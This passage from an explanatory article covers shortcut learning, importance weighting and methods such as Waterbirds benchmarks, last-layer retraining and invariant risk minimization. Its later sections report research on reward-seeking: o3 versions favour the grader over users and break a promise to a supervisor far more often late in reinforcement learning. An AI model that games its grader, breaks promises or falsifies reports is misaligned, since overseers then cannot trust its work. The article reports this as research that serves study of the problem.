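For a weight of 256, the difference is 5.5. If the two scores are 20 apart, the camel's side of the boundary takes up 64 percent of the gap. But training keeps lowering the loss by making the scores larger. Once they are 200 apart, the same difference gives the camel only 51 percent, almost the same as with no weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained an image network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, using 17 weightings ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labeled "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship with that number. The same was true for pictures of other things, such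 as trucks and birds.

Networks trained with different weightings also mostly agreed on individual pictures. Byrd and Lipton trained nine copies of the network for each of 17 weightings and had each group of nine vote on the labels. On average, 82 percent of the groups gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78 percent of copies that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because voting averages out some of the random variation, but they suggest that the weighting had little effect.

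When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the pictures in one class, the network did favor the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. In a survey average, 100 answers with a weight of 2 count as much as 200 answers with a weight of 1, but if a network fits all its training data, doubling the weight of examples may not have the same effect as doubling their number.

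How much this matters depends on how long training lasts. In a test with BERT, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to lose their effect, but developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Byrd and Lipton also weighted whole classes rather than groups defined by a shortcut, so their results are only indirect evidence about a network that relies on the background.

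### Ways to restore the effect

The simplest response is to stop training early. Another is L2 regularization, which penalizes the squares of the parameters and so keeps the scores from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object to both early stopping and L2 regularization because they make the effect of a weight of 19 depend on an apparently unrelated setting, and nobody knows how to choose that setting so that the weight has its intended effect.

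*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) traces the fading effect of the weights to how gradient descent widens the margin between classes. Weights can still help when training ends after a limited number of steps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit then depends both on how the weights change the margin and on how well they match the training data to the target population.

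Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues proposed changing the loss in 2021. If the loss falls like 1/M instead of e^(−M), an example's pull on the boundary falls like 1/M², and the boundary settles where w/M² = 1/M′². The ratio M/M′ is then √w, or 16 for a weight of 256, however large the scores become. The boundary therefore leaves 94 percent of the gap on the camel's side.

Developers can also discard the surplus. In the example, this means keeping 250 photographs from each of the four groups and throwing away the other 9,000. A survey statistician would object to the waste. By a standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, a weighted sample is worth about

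(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

equally weighted answers, which comes to 1,900 for the 10,000 weighted photographs. Discarding leaves only 1,000. But in 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding could protect small groups better than weighting did in networks large enough to fit the whole training set. Their explanation is that such networks prefer solutions in which they have little to memorize. With all 10,000 photographs, a network that goes by the ground has to memorize 5 percent of them. With the balanced 1,000, it would have to memorize half.

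### Results on Waterbirds

Much of this research uses the Waterbirds benchmark, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 4,795 training pictures: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of these pictures. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. Researchers compare methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the network classifies worst, usually waterbirds on land.

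Sagawa and colleagues tried training that minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst,

max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group *g*. In effect, this is importance weighting with weights that rise for a group while its loss is high. It has the same weakness, because a network that fits every picture has a low loss in every group. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 60.0 percent for ordinary training and 76.9 percent for the group-robust method. A much stronger L2 penalty raised the second figure to 84.6 percent but lowered the first to 21.3. The penalty kept the networks from memorizing all the exceptions, and ordinary training then gave up on the small groups.

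In 2021 Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed that discarding surplus pictures until the groups are equal in size does about as well as more elaborate methods. For Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 in all. The table gives the results that Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson compared a year later in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took some of these results from earlier papers.

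| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% |
| Balanced subset of the training pictures | 89.1% |
| Group-robust training | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training, last layer refitted on balanced training pictures | 90.2% |
| Ordinary training, last layer refitted on balanced held-back pictures | 92.9% |

The size of the improvement depends on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent for Sagawa and colleagues, 74.9 percent for Kirichenko and colleagues, and 85.5 percent for Idrissi and colleagues. The balanced subset improves on the last figure by less than 4 points. Careful tuning also used outside knowledge, because the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on separate pictures with known groups.

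### Features that a network learns but does not use

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only a small part of the network. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum

Σ vₖ aₖ(x)

where the aₖ(x) are the outputs of the layer before it, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. They froze everything up to that point and fitted new weights vₖ by logistic regression on equal numbers of pictures from each group. Since the frozen part never changed, it must already have contained enough information to tell waterbirds from landbirds on either background. The original last layer had given too much weight to the outputs that respond to the background.

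A wrong answer on a waterbird in a forest therefore does not show that the network failed to learn what waterbirds look like. However, the correction lowered average accuracy, calculated with the training set's proportions, from 98.1 to 94.2 percent when the researchers used held-back pictures. When the background matches the bird 95 percent of the time, it helps identify the bird, so a method that reduces reliance on the background can score lower on an ordinary test.

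Some of the frozen features came from ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird and which the network had trained on before Waterbirds. In a follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced data and found that group-robust training had not produced better features than ordinary training. The network's design and pretraining mattered more. This suggests that group-robust training mostly changes how the network uses its features.

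Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this explanation in some settings and limits it in others. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, retraining the last block without the shortcut recovered most of the lost accuracy, which also supports it. LaBonte and Muthukumar object that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned both features, which still lacks a theoretical justification. In their XOR model with an almost perfect shortcut, the intended feature barely grows, so a new last layer would have little to use.

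Their proof is more favorable to *Just Train Twice*, a 2021 method that doesn't require group labels for the training examples. Developers train a first network briefly, then give the examples it gets wrong more weight when training a second network. This works if the first network learns the shortcut before anything else, as it does in the XOR model, because its mistakes are then mostly the mismatched examples. Mislabeled pictures would also be among the mistakes, and the extra weight would push the second network to fit their wrong labels.

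### Data that separate the features

Developers can also add examples in which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton paid people to edit about 1,700 movie reviews, changing each as little as possible to turn a positive review negative or a negative one positive. Any word the editors left alone, such as an actor's name, then appears in both the positive and the negative version, so it doesn't help predict the label within these pairs.

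A network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 percent of new original reviews correctly but only 55.7 percent of edited ones. Training on both originals and edits raised accuracy on edited reviews to about 92 percent, partly because the same kind of editor wrote the training and test edits. In 2021 Nitish Joshi and He He found that training on such pairs can also do harm. If editors always reverse a review by swapping "good" for "bad", the network can learn to ignore the words they leave unchanged, even when some of those words express an opinion.

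A different approach uses data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or countries, in which the shortcut predicts the label with different accuracy. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), presents a method for finding features whose relationship with the label stays the same across environments. In its best-known test, the label indicated whether a handwritten digit was below five, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape predicted the label 75 percent of the time. Color predicted it 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other.

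In the pooled data from both environments, color predicts the label 85 percent of the time and shape 75 percent. But a classifier that uses color should be 80 percent confident in the first environment and 90 percent confident in the second, so no single setting is best in both. One that uses shape should be 75 percent confident in either. The method penalizes features whose best final weight differs between environments. In a test where color matched the label only 10 percent of the time, ordinary training scored 17.1 percent and the method scored 66.9 percent.

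The approach has worked less well outside such constructed cases. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a class of linear problems, it can fail unless there are more environments than independent shortcut features. That year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind on seven image datasets and found that none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data.

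Data attribution can help choose which examples to remove. Saachi Jain and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each training example affects the loss on every picture in a separate validation set. They averaged these effects within each group, gave more weight to groups with a high loss, and removed the training examples that scored as most harmful. This improved worst-group accuracy while discarding far fewer pictures than balancing the groups would. Because an example can be harmful for reasons unrelated to its group, the method can keep most of the landbirds on land and remove only the harmful ones.

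All these methods need information that the training examples and their labels do not contain.

| Method | What the developers must know beforehand | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, balancing or group-robust training | Which shortcut to worry about, and the group of every training example | The network fits every example anyway, or a group has no examples |
| Retraining the last layer | The groups for a smaller balanced set | The network never learned the core feature |
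| Edited pairs | Which changes should reverse the label | Editors change only some of the properties that matter |
| Several environments | Which environment each example came from | The shortcut is equally strong in all of them |
| Removal by attribution | The groups in a validation set, or a way to infer them | The influence estimates are wrong, or no remaining example shows the intended rule |

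Jain and colleagues also tested a version that needs no group labels because it infers the groups from patterns in the influence estimates. This version assumes that the largest pattern corresponds to the shortcut that matters.

### When variety favors an unintended rule

For the CoinRun agent, moving the coin in a few percent of the levels was enough to make it look for coins much more often. Adding variety works in such cases because "go right" stops earning the reward in some levels. But some unintended rules keep earning the reward no matter how much developers vary the tasks. One is "find out what the grader rewards, and do that". The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning, and a model that follows this rule is a *reward-seeker*. If the grader rewards the intended behavior in every task, a reward-seeker gives the same answers as a model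 that tries to do the task well.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a mathematical framework to explain why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

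The basic mechanism resembles natural selection. Let p be the share of a model's answers that show some trait, and suppose that training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward. If answers with the trait earn r₁ on average and the others r₀, one round changes the share by

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / average reward

Suppose that 10 percent of answers have the trait and receive a reward of 0.6, while the rest receive 0.5. The trait's share then rises to 11.8 percent, even if the reward formula doesn't include the trait. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. In its toy simulation, the reward depends only on an answer's quality, yet traits positively correlated with quality spread and negatively correlated ones decline. A trait that no answer shows cannot spread,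 because its share is zero.

Variety enters through transfer between tasks. Suppose a fixed amount of training is divided equally among N tasks, and practicing a strategy on one task helps it on each of the others by a fraction c as much. The strategy's effective practice on any one task, as a share of the total, is

(1 + (N − 1)c) / N

With 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one of them (c = 0) gets 1 percent of the practice, while a general strategy with c = 0.1 gets 10.9 percent. With only one task, both would get all of it.

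*Physics of RL*, an online essay, builds a fuller model on this idea. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. This depends mainly on the assumptions that thinking about the grader earns more reward on average and that this skill transfers at least as well as direct skill at the tasks. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly does not make the model any better at that task when it thinks about the grader. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety might mainly favor skills that developers want.

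### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A reward-seeker should change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this to tell the two kinds of model apart. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Their measure is essentially

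rate of a behavior when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader opposes it

with the users, or another authority, taking the opposite side each time. Naming only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a helpful model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law. The versions differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

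In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
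|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also responded more strongly than the early one in a second test on falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the range of training tasks may not remove this tendency, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as an honest model.

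The measurements are consistent with the prediction about varied training but do not test it, because the four versions differ in how much training they had received and nobody compared varied training with narrow training of the same length. The method also partly failed a check on models deliberately trained to please a known authority. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to the weak training of that model, which started from one that already favored the grader.

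In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 may behave differently from o3 because it is a different model with different training, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce the tendency. Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. OpenAI reports that training aimed at beneficial traits improved behavior in situations outside the training data, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

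### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act can catch

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes representative data a legal requirement for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and complete as possible for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take account of the setting where people will use the system.

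Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A check of this kind would catch many of the failures familiar to survey researchers. It could show that a hospital's records include almost no children, that a face dataset consists mostly of lighter-skinned people, or that annotators labeled zebu cattle as camels. A careful reviewer might also notice that one hospital supplied most of the pneumonia cases. To find the problem with asthma patients, a reviewer would have to ask how doctors had treated them, because their records were accurate and typical of the hospitals'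 patients.

Inspecting the data cannot reveal which of the several rules that fit the data a network has learned, or whether it relies too heavily on an easy feature. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained would all have had the same data documentation, but they behaved differently in stress tests. To find such differences, developers have to test the finished model, for example by swapping the background, moving the coin or changing the information the model has about its grader. Article 15 of the Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and these tests would be evidence of compliance.
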